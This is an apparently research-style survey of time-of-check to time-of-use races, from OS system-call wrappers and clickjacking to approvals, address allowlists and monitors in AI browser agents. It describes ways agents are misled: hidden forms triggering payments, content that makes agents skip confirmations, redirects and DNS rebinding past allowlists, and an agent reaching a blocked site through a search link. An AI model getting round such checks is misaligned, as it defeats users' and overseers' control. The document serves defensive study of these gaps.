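Watson preferred to put the checks inside the kernel's own code, near the point of use, rather than at the kernel's edge. Linux Security Modules and similar frameworks for FreeBSD and Apple's Mac OS X do this. By the time the security module runs its check, the kernel has turned the name into a particular file or process, and the module checks that object. The kernel can also lock the object to prevent changes until both the check and the operation are complete. In a 2007 Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the work, *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, Watson says that system-call wrappers "are a bad idea" unless one is willing to rewrite the operating system around messages.

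The frameworks don't all give the same protection. FreeBSD's TrustedBSD framework requires the kernel to hold the relevant locks at each check. Apple's kauth lets the kernel consult an ordinary process about a decision, but the kernel can't hold some of its locks while it waits for an answer. This trade-off is a problem for agents, whose guardrails are often slow. A rule that runs in microseconds can work under a lock, but a language model that needs several seconds, or a person who is away from the screen, would block everything else that needs the locked object.

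### Filters that read less

Seccomp, a filtering facility in Linux, avoids argument races by preventing filters from reading data that could change after the check. A program installs a small filter that the kernel runs on each system call. The filter can read the call's number and direct arguments, but it can't follow pointers into the program's memory. The Linux kernel document *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* gives this restriction as the reason filters avoid the time-of-check to time-of-use attacks that are common in interposition systems. The GSWTK wrappers that passed Watson's inspection were safe for much the same reason.

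The drawback is that the filter can't base decisions on data it can't read, so it can stop a program from opening files but can't allow one file name and block another. The Linux kernel documentation therefore says that filtering "isn't a sandbox" and suggests combining it with other protections, such as a security module. Sometimes the only safe choice is to block a call completely. According to *clone3() + seccomp = bad* (DemiMarie, 2025), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, this often happens to clone3(), a call for starting processes and threads, because its parameters are in a block of memory that seccomp can't inspect. A browser wrapper built on the same principle might check only the type of action and any literal text to be typed. Web pages couldn't race this wrapper, but it also couldn't distinguish a click on "Continue" from a click on "Place order".

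Linux later added user notification, which provides the missing information. A filter can forward a call to a supervisor, a separate process that can read the program's memory, while the calling thread waits. This closely resembles Janus. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* says the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions about the system call". If the supervisor replies "continue", the kernel reads the arguments again, and an attacker may have rewritten them during the wait.

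The supervisor may instead perform the operation itself and return the result. A container manager, which runs programs in isolated environments, can attach a disk this way for a program that isn't allowed to do so. According to the manual, the "continue" response is safe only if the kernel or some other mechanism would still block the call after a dangerous change. The kernel documentation also recommends copying all arguments before deciding anything about them. This gives the supervisor consistent facts to judge, but it helps only if the supervisor then acts on the copy.

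### When the checker fails

A wrapper also needs a rule for when no verdict arrives. Under Systrace, the kernel stops every monitored program if the monitoring process dies. If a signal wakes a program before the verdict on its call arrives, the kernel denies the call. Each request also carries a sequence number, so the kernel can't apply a late answer to a different call. A browser wrapper likewise needs to tie each approval to a specific action. Otherwise, if the agent proposes a different click before the approval arrives, the wrapper may apply the approval to the wrong click.

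Similarly, if a seccomp filter forwards a call and no supervisor is listening, the call fails with an error. The program may abandon a call while the supervisor is examining it, then reuse the memory for something else. The manual therefore tells supervisors to read the program's memory, then confirm that the call is still waiting before they use what they read. If it isn't, they must discard what they read.

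### Faster wrappers, and the calls they miss

Consulting a separate process is slow. In Provos's tests, a simple system call took 0.35 microseconds normally and 38 microseconds when Systrace had to consult a separate process. Many recent interposition systems therefore run inside the program they monitor, often by rewriting its machine code so that system calls go to the monitor first.

Sturm, Schelfhout and colleagues point out in *Secpoline* that a compromised program can alter a monitor that shares its memory, unless something separates the two. Their system uses a hardware feature to isolate the monitor's memory while keeping the monitor in the program's process. A guardrail that runs as a script inside a web page has a similar weakness, because the page's own scripts may be able to interfere with it.

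It is also hard to ensure that the monitor is always invoked. In *Clair Obscur*, Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025) examined two leading systems of this type, zpoline and lazypoline, and found that both missed some calls and that programs could switch them off. Even ls, a small Unix program that lists files, made over 100 system calls before the monitor had loaded. These problems can occur without an attacker. The researchers first noticed one when a program in their own test suite accidentally disabled the monitor.

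Their replacement, K23, uses a slow but complete method while a program starts, then switches to a faster one, with a fallback for calls that the fast method doesn't cover. If a program tries to turn off the fallback, K23 stops the program. In server and database tests, K23's versions kept about 98% of normal performance on average, compared with 57% for a system that used the fallback for every call. Gómez Moreno and colleagues list five pitfalls that K23 avoids, but none of them concerns an argument that changes between the check and the call. A security policy built on K23 would have to handle such changes separately.

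## Web pages that change under a person's click, 2004 to 2024

When a person uses a web page, the check is a look at the screen and the use is the click that follows. The page can change faster than the person reacts, so browser makers faced the problem of outdated checks long before agents used the web.

### Dialogs that appear mid-click

In *Race conditions in security dialogs*, Ruderman (2004) reported flaws in Mozilla, Internet Explorer and Opera that depended on human reaction time. In one version, a web page asks visitors to type a word to prove they are human. Partway through the word, the page tries to install software, and the browser opens a dialog asking for permission. The last letter of the word is also the keyboard shortcut for "Yes", so a visitor who keeps typing approves the installation before reading the question. Another version uses a double-click, where the first click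 opens the dialog and the second lands on "Yes".

Firefox responded by keeping the "Install" button inactive for three seconds after the dialog appeared. Ruderman thought the only other possible fix was to prevent untrusted pages from opening the dialog at all. Some users set the delay to zero because it annoyed them and they believed its purpose was to make them read the text. Ruderman noted that advanced users were the most exposed, because they type and double-click faster than they react to something unexpected.

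A shorter delay might have been enough, but Ruderman expected the safe minimum to be hard to determine, because an attacker can slow people's reactions with a complicated task or a busy screen. Attackers beat Dean and Hu's repeated file checks in a similar way, by slowing the program down. Ruderman also suggested opening the dialog only after the user clicked an indicator in the status bar. The page would then have no control over when the dialog appeared, and the browser wouldn't need a delay.

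### Clickjacking and context

In clickjacking, one website tricks a person into clicking on part of another. *Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a page that offers a free iPad. The page embeds Facebook's "Like" button in a frame (a window onto another site), makes it transparent and lays it over the "claim your iPad" button. When a logged-in Facebook user clicks to claim the iPad, Facebook receives a real click on "Like" and tells the user's friends that the user likes the attacker's site.

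A site can defend itself by telling browsers not to show it in frames, usually with the X-Frame-Options header. That doesn't work for a "Like" button, which is meant to appear in a frame on other people's pages.

Huang and colleagues argued that the root cause is a person acting on a sensitive control out of context, and they divided context into two parts. Visual integrity means the person can fully see both the control and the real pointer, which the transparent "Like" button prevents. Temporal integrity means the person has had enough time to understand what they are clicking. A button that appears under the pointer just before a click violates temporal integrity, even if it is in plain view. Huang and colleagues compared this violation to a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, except that "the race condition happens to a human rather than a program".

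### How InContext judges a click

Their defence, InContext, lets a site mark its sensitive controls. When someone clicks on one, the browser takes a screenshot through the operating system, crops it to the control's position, and compares it with an image of the control drawn alone on a blank surface. If the two differ, something is covering or altering the control, so the browser cancels the click and notifies the site. In a prototype built on Internet Explorer 9, this added at most about 30 milliseconds to a click.

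Huang and colleagues decided against comparing the screen with a stored picture of the control, because browsers draw the same code slightly differently and some content changes legitimately, such as the amount due at a checkout. InContext therefore makes both pictures at the moment of the click. Comparing them shows whether the control is fully visible at that moment, but not whether its appearance has changed since the person decided to click. If the price on a marked "buy" button rises from $500 to $700 before the click, both pictures show $700 and the comparison passes.

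InContext handles changes over time separately, by ignoring clicks until the control has been fully visible and stationary for a minimum period. People typically need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a visual change, so someone who clicks sooner was probably aiming at whatever was there before. The prototype restarted its timer when the window came into focus or when the control moved, changed size or became fully visible, so a new price in the same space wouldn't restart it.

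Huang and colleagues also proposed a rule that doesn't depend on a timer. If a control appears under the pointer, the browser ignores clicks on it until the person moves the pointer out and back in.

### What the user experiments found

In February 2012, Huang and colleagues recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each. They randomly assigned these people to 27 combinations of attack and defence, and analysed results from 2,064 participants. Most of those excluded had been assigned to attacks on the "Like" button, but the researchers could not confirm that they were logged in to Facebook. The attacks used harmless replicas of real controls. The table gives results from two of the three experiments.

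| Attack | Defence | Participants who clicked the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fake pointer, leading to webcam access | None | 31 of 72 (43%) |
| Fake pointer, leading to webcam access | Screen freezes around the dialog as the real pointer approaches | 3 of 72 (4%) |
| Double-click, leading to access to a Google account | None | 43 of 90 (48%) |
| Double-click, leading to access to a Google account | Clicks ignored for 250 milliseconds | 2 of 91 (2%) |
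| Double-click, leading to access to a Google account | Clicks ignored for 500 milliseconds | 1 of 89 (1%) |
| Double-click, leading to access to a Google account | Pointer must leave and re-enter | 0 of 88 |

Freezing the screen brought webcam approvals down to about the level of a control group, in which 4 of 68 people allowed access without any trick. The double-click results are strong evidence that a short delay protects against last-moment changes, but the differences among the three double-click defences are too small to rank them. Huang and colleagues simulated the defences on the test pages, and their prototype did not include the pointer defences, so the results support the design more than any finished product.

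The third experiment was a fast clicking game with a $100 prize, in which a "Like" button replaced one of the targets. With a fake pointer and no defence, 83 of 84 players clicked the button, 78 of them the first time their pointer reached it. In another group, the button appeared openly as the next target, and 83 of 84 clicked it. With several defences combined, including a half-second wait after the pointer entered the button, 45 of 73 still clicked, but only 3 did so on the first pass. InContext can only help people who don't realise what they are clicking, and many players had evidently noticed the button, moved the pointer around it for several seconds and then clicked anyway.

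### What an embedded control can find out

Huang later worked with Kaminsky and Maone on a proposed web standard with similar aims, *User Interface Security and the Visibility API* (2016). Their working draft let an embedded page ask the browser to flag or intercept clicks if its display had changed recently, by default within the previous 800 milliseconds. They dropped the comparison of pictures because reading pixels back from the graphics processor is slow and can leak information between sites. Instead, the browser would draw the protected content on top of everything else. They warned that the protection could never be complete, because the attacks exploit people's perception. *Clickjacking Revisited* (2013) had already described five perceptual attacks that got past the defences of the time, some with a success rate of 100%.

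Chrome adopted a more limited tool, the second version of IntersectionObserver. The first version reported when an element scrolled into view, but it couldn't detect whether the surrounding page had covered an embedded control or made it transparent. In 2019, developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, proposed adding a visibility test to guard against both attacks on users and advertising fraud. One of their demonstrations involved an embedded payment control.

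web.dev's *Trust is good, observation is best* explains that a positive result means nothing covers the element and no visual effect hides or alters it. The browser may report a visible element as hidden, but must never report a hidden or altered one as visible. Even an element with 99% opacity fails the test. The site can then decide which clicks to accept. web.dev's sample code counts a click on an advertisement only if the advertisement has been fully visible for at least 800 milliseconds.

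The guarantee covers only how the browser displays an element, so an element can pass the test even if the person meant to click something else. On the *Forbes* homepage, an advertisement that loaded over the reading view could pass because it was in full view. The price on a visible "buy" button can also change without affecting the result. Reports can be slightly out of date too, since the browser must leave at least 100 milliseconds between them.

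Chrome and Edge have the test but Firefox and Safari don't, and about 9% of page loads use it, according to web-platform-dx's *Intersection observer visibility tracking*. The option is also missing from the interface in W3C's *Intersection Observer* (2023), a published draft of the standard. If a browser lacks the test, web.dev's sample code treats the element as visible. That may be tolerable for counting advertisement clicks, but it would be unsafe for a payment button, which would accept clicks without the check.

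### Holes still open in 2023 and 2024

A fixed delay can itself help an attacker. *CVE-2023-6867*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in Firefox versions before 121. After a click, a popup took about as long to disappear as Firefox's delay on permission prompts lasted. An attacker could use this timing to lure people into clicking where the button to grant permission was about to appear.

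In December 2024, Yibelo (2024) reported a double-click attack that avoids the usual defences against clickjacking. A page persuades a visitor to double-click. The first click closes the window in front, and the second lands on a real permission page from another site, which may give the attacker access to the visitor's account. The speed of the double-click makes no difference. The permission page isn't in a frame, so rules against framing don't apply. Browsers now withhold most login cookies from framed sites, but this page opens normally with the visitor logged in.

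Infosecurity Magazine's *New DoubleClickjacking Attack Bypasses Protections* called the vulnerability "previously overlooked". The mechanics were partly new, but Huang and colleagues' double-click attack in 2012 had also targeted a permission page that refused framing, and Ruderman had described the basic trick in 2004. Yibelo demonstrated the attack on Salesforce, Slack and Shopify and said nearly every site was vulnerable, but did not measure how many people would fall for it. The nearest available figure comes from Huang and colleagues, whose attack fooled 43 of 90 people.

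Yibelo found that Dropbox, Stripe and GitHub already protected themselves with scripts that keep important buttons disabled until the visitor moves the mouse or uses the keyboard. He also proposed a header that would let sites have browsers restrict rapid switching between windows during a double-click. Until browsers offer something like it, each site has to add its own protection.

### A person's half second and an agent's several seconds

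Jiang and colleagues say that people easily notice and avoid changes like the late advertisement on *Forbes*. That is reasonable if the advertisement loads a second or two before the click, but people in the double-click experiment often failed when the change came at the last moment. An agent can miss the change in both cases.

The difference can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose someone clicks on the basis of a view that is *r* seconds old, and the browser ignores clicks for *d* seconds after a change. The browser then catches every change since that view only if

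*d* ≥ *r*.

For a person watching the screen, *r* is a few hundred milliseconds, so a delay of 500 or 800 milliseconds is usually enough. For the desktop agent that Xu timed, *r* averaged 6.51 seconds, so an 800-millisecond delay covers only about the last eighth of it. If a button moves three seconds before the click, a person has time to notice, but the agent is still working from the old screenshot and the browser accepts its click.

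A longer delay is not a good solution. The 2016 draft allowed up to ten seconds, which would cover Xu's average but not the longest gap, 13.23 seconds. A ten-second delay would also block every click on a protected control that moved more often than that. Websites could not easily set a longer delay for agents alone because, as Jones and colleagues point out, sites can't reliably distinguish an agent's actions from the user's.

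Waiting also helps people because they keep looking at the page, which most agents don't do. Huang and colleagues imagined an attack that would get around a delay by asking someone to position the mouse, close their eyes and click five seconds later. An agent that plans each step from a single screenshot likewise can't see what changes before it clicks. Rules that require pointer movement may not help it either. If the agent's software moves the pointer to the chosen coordinates before clicking, it can satisfy the rule without taking another screenshot.

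Comparison carries over to agents better. A browser can't detect exactly what a person saw or when they last looked, so InContext has to combine a picture of the current page with a delay. An agent's software has the screenshot that the model used, and can compare it with the live page just before the click, however long the model took to decide. Researchers tested this approach on agents in 2026. It could catch the visible price change that InContext's two pictures would miss.

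Comparing the page with an old screenshot would also bring back the problem that led Huang and colleagues to reject stored pictures. InContext redraws its reference at each click, so an animated button still matches. An old screenshot doesn't change, so even a ticking clock on the page would cause a mismatch.

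## Approvals, address checks and redirects in browser agents since 2025

Companies that ship browser agents rely mainly on approvals, which can cover a single click or everything on a website. Some of these companies don't describe any further check between the approval and the action.

### What people and models approve

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks, has a browser that runs on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes separate approvals for websites and for actions. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new site. Users can instead have it review each address and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or they can allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. ChatGPT also asks in the chat for approval of actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a payment, even on a site the user has already allowed.

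The user approves a website in one case and a description of an action in the other. In the July 2026 version of the guide, OpenAI advised users to check the website and the intended recipient before confirming. At sign-in, a review model also checks the request and the place where the password will go for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the live site before typing. The guide doesn't describe any check of the page between the user's approval and the agent's click. OpenAI's sample code for developers does include one, so the company is aware of the problem, but the guide doesn't show whether the product works the same way.

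Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, has three modes, which Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* sets out:

- In "Manually approve", the older side panel shows a plan that lists the websites and the approach, and Claude works within the plan once the user accepts it. The newer panel has no plan. Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow it once or allow everything on that website.
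- "Automatically approve" is the default in the newer panel. Claude reviews each action for safety before it happens and blocks any it judges unsafe. If it keeps running into blocks, it goes back to asking the user about each step.
- "Skip all approvals" removes both the questions and the automatic review.

Claude asks before downloading a file, entering sensitive information or granting an authorization, even on a site that the user always allows. The guide does not mention comparing the page before and after approval.

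Anthropic also forbids Claude to make purchases or permanently delete emails in any mode. A ban on purchases can't go stale as an approval can, because it applies whatever the item or price. But someone or something still has to recognise the purchase. If a "Continue" button changed to "Place order" after the screenshot, Claude could break the rule by accident.

In Google's design for Chrome, a second model called the User Alignment Critic runs after the planning model and approves or rejects each proposed action based on whether it serves the user's goal (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). The critic receives only metadata about the action, so hostile text on a page can't reach it directly. But without access to the page, it also can't detect that the page has changed.

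Chrome also limits which origins the agent may use. An origin is the protocol, host name and port in an address, which together identify a site. In the full design, the agent may read from one set of origins but click and type only on a smaller set. The first version tracked only the smaller set. Users must confirm visits to certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and any sign-in with a saved password. Parker says the agent "will try to pause" before making a purchase or sending a message, and either ask permission or leave the step to the user. Google's wording was firmer by August 2026. Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action.

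Developers who use Browser Use, open-source software for building browser agents, give approval in advance by listing the domains an agent may visit. According to Browser Use's *Safety*, "example.com" on this list matches only HTTPS addresses at exactly that host, and a wildcard adds its subdomains. Developers can tie passwords to domains in the same way, which limits the damage if the browser reaches an unexpected site.

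Approvals in the chat also depend on the agent recognising that it should ask. In their 2025 tests, Jones and colleagues found confirmation prompts "probabilistic and fragile". Misleading content could make an agent classify a risky action as harmless and skip the question. They tested mainly Operator, an OpenAI agent that is no longer available, so current products may do better or worse.

### How a confirmation lengthens the gap

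A user who answers an approval request immediately adds a few seconds to the gap between check and use, but some products can run while the user is away. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer. When it needs confirmation, it pauses until the user reads the message.

One of OpenAI's suggested tasks is to find an appointment at the DMV, the American driver-licensing office, and prepare the booking for approval. Suppose the agent reaches the last page at noon with Tuesday at 10:15 selected and asks whether to book it. The user reads the message at 12:40 and agrees. By then the site may have released that slot and selected the next free one, on Thursday afternoon, without moving the "Confirm booking" button. Almost all of this forty-minute gap is spent waiting for the user.

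The question was complete and correct at noon, so a better summary would not have helped. The user approved a sentence that included a date, but the agent then carried out a click, which contains no date. To hold the agent to what the user agreed to, software would have to read the date from the page again just before the click and refuse to continue if it differed from the one the user approved. The summary may also leave out something the user cares about, such as a cancellation fee, which the agent also accepts by clicking.

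Approving an address is more exact because its text stays the same however long the user takes to decide, although the server's response to it can change. OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism detects when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a link to a car search service that would reveal that the user lives in London.

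The wait matters less if the person is looking at the page when the action happens. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, had a "watch mode" that required supervision on some sites (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*). The agent in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, pauses on financial sites to make sure the user is watching (OpenAI, *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*). A watching user can stop the agent, though probably not in the last half second before a click.

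Chrome's option to hand the final step to the user works better. The user sees the live price and presses the button, so the only remaining risk is that the page changes just before the click.

Asking for approval more often would narrow what each approval covers, but people tire of the questions. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through prompts without thinking. Anthropic's automatic mode asks fewer questions, but Anthropic still recommends staying close, or returning to manual approval, for work that involves money or messages.

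### Chrome's test after approval

Chrome offers the clearest public evidence of a check between approval and action, because much of its code is open. By June 2026, Chromium (2025), the code Google builds Chrome on, included a check that runs immediately before each of the agent's actions. If the check fails, Chrome logs "TOCTOU Check Failed" and does not carry out the action.

For this check, Chromium stores the page's content as the agent last observed it. Chromium's developers explain in a comment that the check is synchronous, meaning the browser finishes it before doing anything else, so that the browser's state has no chance to change further.

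According to the Chromium file that handles clicks and typing (Chromium, 2025), Chrome first confirms that the tab and the frame still exist. If the agent specified its target by coordinates, Chrome compares the frame at that point in the stored observation with the frame there now, and refuses the action if they differ. If these checks pass, Chrome sends the target's recorded identity and position to the part of the browser that runs the page.

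On the *Forbes* homepage, this comparison could stop a click if the late advertisement loaded in a separate frame from another site. It would not detect an advertisement that the page drew in its own frame, or a new ticket price. It also compares the page with the agent's last observation, not with the approval prompt a person answered, so it doesn't enforce the terms of an approval.

If there is no stored observation, Chrome can't compare frames and lets the action continue, whereas a wrapper that fails safe would refuse it. A developer noted this case in a code comment but left open how to handle it.

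### When an approved address leads elsewhere

An address can pass an allowlist and still take the browser to a site that isn't on the list. Suppose that shop.example is on the list and other.example is not:

1. The agent proposes to open a page at shop.example. The wrapper finds the host on the list and allows the action.
2. The browser sends the request, and the server replies with a redirect to other.example.
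3. The browser requests the second address at once, without consulting the agent or the wrapper.
4. The agent's next screenshot shows a page from other.example.

OpenAI says lists of trusted sites aren't enough, partly because many legitimate sites offer redirects that an attacker can route traffic through.

If shop.example always redirects to the same place, a check that misses the redirect is incomplete, but nothing has changed between check and use. The redirect becomes a time-of-check to time-of-use fault when the server can change its reply. For example, if a wrapper requests the address first to find out where it leads, the server could give the browser a different reply a second later. Watson's system-call wrappers had a similar weakness when they and the kernel each read the same argument from memory.

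HTTP redirects also differ in what the browser sends to the new URL. A request has a method, usually GET to fetch something or POST to submit something, and a POST normally has a body, such as the contents of a form. After a 303 redirect, the browser requests the new URL with GET and drops the body. Browsers treat a submitted form the same way after a 301 or 302. After a 307 or 308, the browser must repeat the method and resend the body. If a user approves sending a delivery address to shop.example and its server replies with a 307 redirect to other.example, the browser also sends the delivery address to other.example.

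A page can also use a script to send the browser to another address. The server returns an ordinary page, so a wrapper that checks only for HTTP redirects misses the navigation. The script can run at any time after the page loads, so even a wrapper that checks the address on arrival may approve a page that later sends the browser elsewhere.

A third problem arises when the web address stays the same but its host name leads to a different machine. Before connecting, a browser looks up the name in the domain name system, which returns a numeric address that the name's owner can change. A wrapper may look up the name and find a public server, but the browser may then look it up again and get the address of a device on the user's private network. Neither an allowlist of names nor a comparison of origins can detect this, because the name is the same both times. Secure connections help, since the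 second machine would need a valid certificate for the name. A more direct fix is to connect to the numeric address that passed the check, which is a form of early binding, as with a Unix file descriptor.

### Before navigation, after arrival or at every request

A wrapper can check an address before navigation starts, after it finishes, or each time the browser sends a request. The table shows what each check catches.

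| Time of check | HTTP redirect | Navigation by script | Host name that resolves differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's navigation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| After arrival | Caught, but the new site has already received the request | Caught late, if the check runs on every arrival | Missed |
| At every request | Stopped before the browser contacts the new site | Stopped before the browser contacts the new site | Caught only if the check covers the numeric address used for the connection |

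A check on the agent's own navigation commands also misses navigation through clicked links. In a small experiment in *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked a Browser Use agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

Browser Use checks an address before navigation starts, and its security component also listens for completed navigations and new tabs. OpenClaw, another open-source agent, also checks at both stages. The documentation in a change called *fix(security): harden browser SSRF defaults and migrate legacy key* describes a check before the request and a "best-effort" check of the final address, intended to reduce attacks that use redirects. OpenClaw's strict mode also blocks private network destinations, but the default setting allows them.

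Checking the URL on arrival can stop the agent from doing anything more on the wrong site, but it can't undo what the browser has already sent. OpenAI was concerned about an attack in which someone tricks an agent into opening a URL that contains private data, such as an email address. The attacker can read the data in the server's log as soon as the request arrives, so closing the page afterwards doesn't keep the data private.

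Chrome checks the navigation while it is under way. One function in Chromium handles both the start of a navigation and each redirect, so a redirect to other.example would get its own check. Under the rules in Chromium (2025), Chrome first applies the organisation's policy and Google's lists of allowed and blocked sites. If neither decides the case, Chrome lets the agent move within the same origin but holds any navigation to a different one while it checks whether the site is sensitive and whether the agent already has permission for it. For a new origin, Chrome queries a server, asks the user or continues, depending on the settings.

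Because Chrome holds the navigation, the browser can't go on to the new site while the decision is pending. When Chrome asks for approval, it cancels the navigation if nothing is available to answer or if the reply contains no clear permission. Approval covers the whole origin, so once a user has confirmed a site, Chrome doesn't ask again, even for a very different page there. The gate applies only to the main page, not to requests that a page makes in the background.

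The allowlist in agent-browser, a program that lets agents control a browser, applies to navigations, to the images and scripts a page loads, and to WebSockets, which are connections that stay open for continuous updates.

Before an agent opens a link automatically, OpenAI checks whether the exact address is already known to be public, not whether the site is trustworthy. A separate crawler, with no access to conversations or accounts, builds the index of public addresses. If the address is in the index, the agent may load it. Otherwise, ChatGPT tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. Chrome also restricts model-written addresses to known public ones.

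The result of this test stays valid even if the server later returns different content, because an address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain that user's secrets. But the test covers only data in the address. OpenAI notes that it doesn't show that the page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

### Fixed flaws in address checks

Even a check made at the right time fails if it interprets the address differently from the browser. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025) describes such a flaw in Browser Use and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. A web address may contain a login name before the host name, and the allowlist code could mistake a domain in that position for the real destination. Researchers at ARIMLABS.AI found the flaw by reading the source code. A duplicate entry, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-f54f-hr32-586f* (2025), lists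 0.1.45 as the first fixed version.

In this case, the wrapper and the browser interpreted the same address differently, as Janus and the kernel did with file paths. Nothing changed between check and use. A wrapper can avoid this fault by using the browser's own interpretation of the address.

Browser makers also make mistakes with redirects. In *Blocked website bypasses restriction by redirecting to a different domain*, jlee53 (March 2026) reported that WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, might not properly block restricted domains that redirect. WebKit's developers have fixed the bug, which concerned web content restrictions rather than agents.

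### Enforcing the policy on the request

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argue that software should decide on permission at each tool call rather than grant broad trust at the start. In a browser, even a check at the tool call can come too early, because the agent's call is "click here" and an order, for example, is sent only when the page turns that click into a request.

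CELLMATE, a Chrome extension, checks requests when the browser is about to send them. Meng and colleagues give the example of an agent that may spend no more than $50 on an Amazon purchase. A file called an agent sitemap records that a POST request to a certain checkout address means "PlaceOrder". A policy attaches a spending limit to that action. The limit is then a commit condition, which is a stated fact that must hold when an action takes effect. When the browser is about to send the request, the extension looks up its meaning in the sitemap, compares the total with the limit, and allows or blocks the request.

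If a layout shift makes a click meant for "Continue" land on "Place order", CELLMATE still intercepts a "PlaceOrder" request and applies the policy for orders. It does the same if the agent presses Enter instead of clicking a button. If a redirect sends the browser to an unrelated domain, the extension blocks that request by default.

A language model chooses the policies from a ready-made list after reading the user's task but no web content, and the user confirms the result. Meng and colleagues tested three models on 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks. Each model chose exactly the right policies in at least 94% of tasks in every category. Results were weaker in the 32 shopping tasks that needed values such as spending limits, where the models got both the policy and the values right 81% to 97% of the time, so the user's confirmation still matters.

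The CELLMATE paper also reports a test of the enforcement on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. In the test, 12 scripts acted as a fully hijacked agent and tried, for example, to delete projects or steal access tokens, while the policy allowed only reading and writing issues. CELLMATE blocked all 12, which is good evidence that the extension enforces its policy. But every attack needed an action that the policy already excluded, and none of the scripts tested a page that changed between approval and click.

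The extension slowed navigation slightly. A series of 11 page navigations took 13.93 seconds without it and between 14.94 and 16.02 seconds with it, an increase of 7.25% to 15%. In practice, the model's planning time would hide most of the added delay.

Coverage is a bigger limitation. The researchers wrote the GitLab sitemap by hand for 51 operations, and they expect websites to maintain such files in future. If an entry is missing or wrong, the user has only the protection available without CELLMATE. The extension doesn't interpret WebSocket messages, which often use site-specific formats. It also can't prevent misuse of a permitted action, so an agent allowed to comment on issues could post a harmful comment. Repetition is easier to control. A $50 limit would allow two orders of $49, so CELLMATE can also count requests and permit only one.

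Meng and colleagues say CELLMATE blocks all time-of-check to time-of-use attacks on the interface, because it never relies on the interface to interpret an action. That is true when it identifies an order, but not when it checks the price. Amazon's order request doesn't contain the cart total, so CELLMATE copies the total from the checkout page and keeps it after the page has gone. If the agent adds an item and checks out before the page shows the new total, the extension compares the old total with the limit.

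One proposed interim remedy is to slow down an agent that makes changes in quick succession, so that the page has time to update. A full solution depends partly on the website. Amazon, for instance, disables its checkout button while it recalculates the total after the quantity changes.

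## Measurements of the gap in agents, 2025 to 2026

When Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE, no page changed between the approval and the click. Other researchers have changed pages, apps and windows in that interval to see whether the agent would act anyway. In July 2025 the time-of-check to time-of-use fault was only a suspected cause of one misdirected click. By the end of 2026 researchers had timed the gap in several agents and counted failures in many more. Most of those failures followed changes that researchers made deliberately, so they are good evidence that agents can fail this way but much weaker evidence of how often they do.

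### A suspected cause, July 2025

Jones and colleagues built a blog landing page with one visible button, "Enter the blog". A form from another site was hidden under the button, and submitting it set off a simulated payment. They asked OpenAI's Operator to enter the blog and summarise the latest post. Operator clicked the button, which submitted the form under the user's login without any request for confirmation.

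They named two root causes, a time-of-check to time-of-use mismatch and the other site's inability to tell the agent's click from the user's. The first describes Operator's design fairly but doesn't fit this test very well, because the hidden form was there both when Operator looked and when it clicked. A second look just before the click would have found nothing new. The test is closer to the transparent "Like" button of 2012 than to the late advertisement on *Forbes*.

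Jones and colleagues did not measure a delay or change a page during one. They reproduced the same classes of weakness in several other agents, which they don't name. They reported the problems to OpenAI, which has since added mitigations.

### Counting opportunities, August 2025

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), the first study to measure the fault, examined the time between consecutive calls that agents make to software tools, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a bank account. For example, an agent might read a calendar, find Thursday free, and then book it with a second call. If someone else books Thursday between the two calls, the agent relies on outdated information.

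TOCTOU-Bench consists of 66 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test suite with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts. It leaves out the tasks meant for prompt injection and those that need only one tool call. Each task was labelled by hand, and counted as exposed if an early call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. Of the 66 tasks, 56 (85%) were exposed.

The figure is high because so many useful tasks involve looking something up and then acting on it. Lilienthal and Hong used the suite's reference solutions to identify the 56 tasks in which a change could matter. They didn't alter a calendar or a balance while an agent was running, so the count doesn't measure how often agents went wrong.

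Lilienthal and Hong also tried three defences on these tasks, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model:

- **Prompt rewriting.** A model rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of exposed plans fell from 55 to 53, and no safe task became exposed. They think the effect was small because the requests were so explicit that they left the agent little choice of tools.
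- **Detection.** GPT-4o reads the descriptions of the tools and marks every pair that could form a risky check and use. A monitor then watches for those pairs, halts the call and alerts the user. It caught 25% of the exposed cases in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. The descriptions alone were too little to go on, since the human labellers had also considered what the user was asking for.
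- **Fusing two calls.** Software replaces a risky pair of calls with one combined tool. In the Slack tasks this cut the average time between the two steps from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

Fusing is the most promising of the three. Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused call as atomic, but it leaves a gap of 0.07 seconds in which something could still intervene. Fusing saves the time the model would have spent reading the first result. If that result was supposed to affect the decision, someone has to specify in advance which results should stop the second step.

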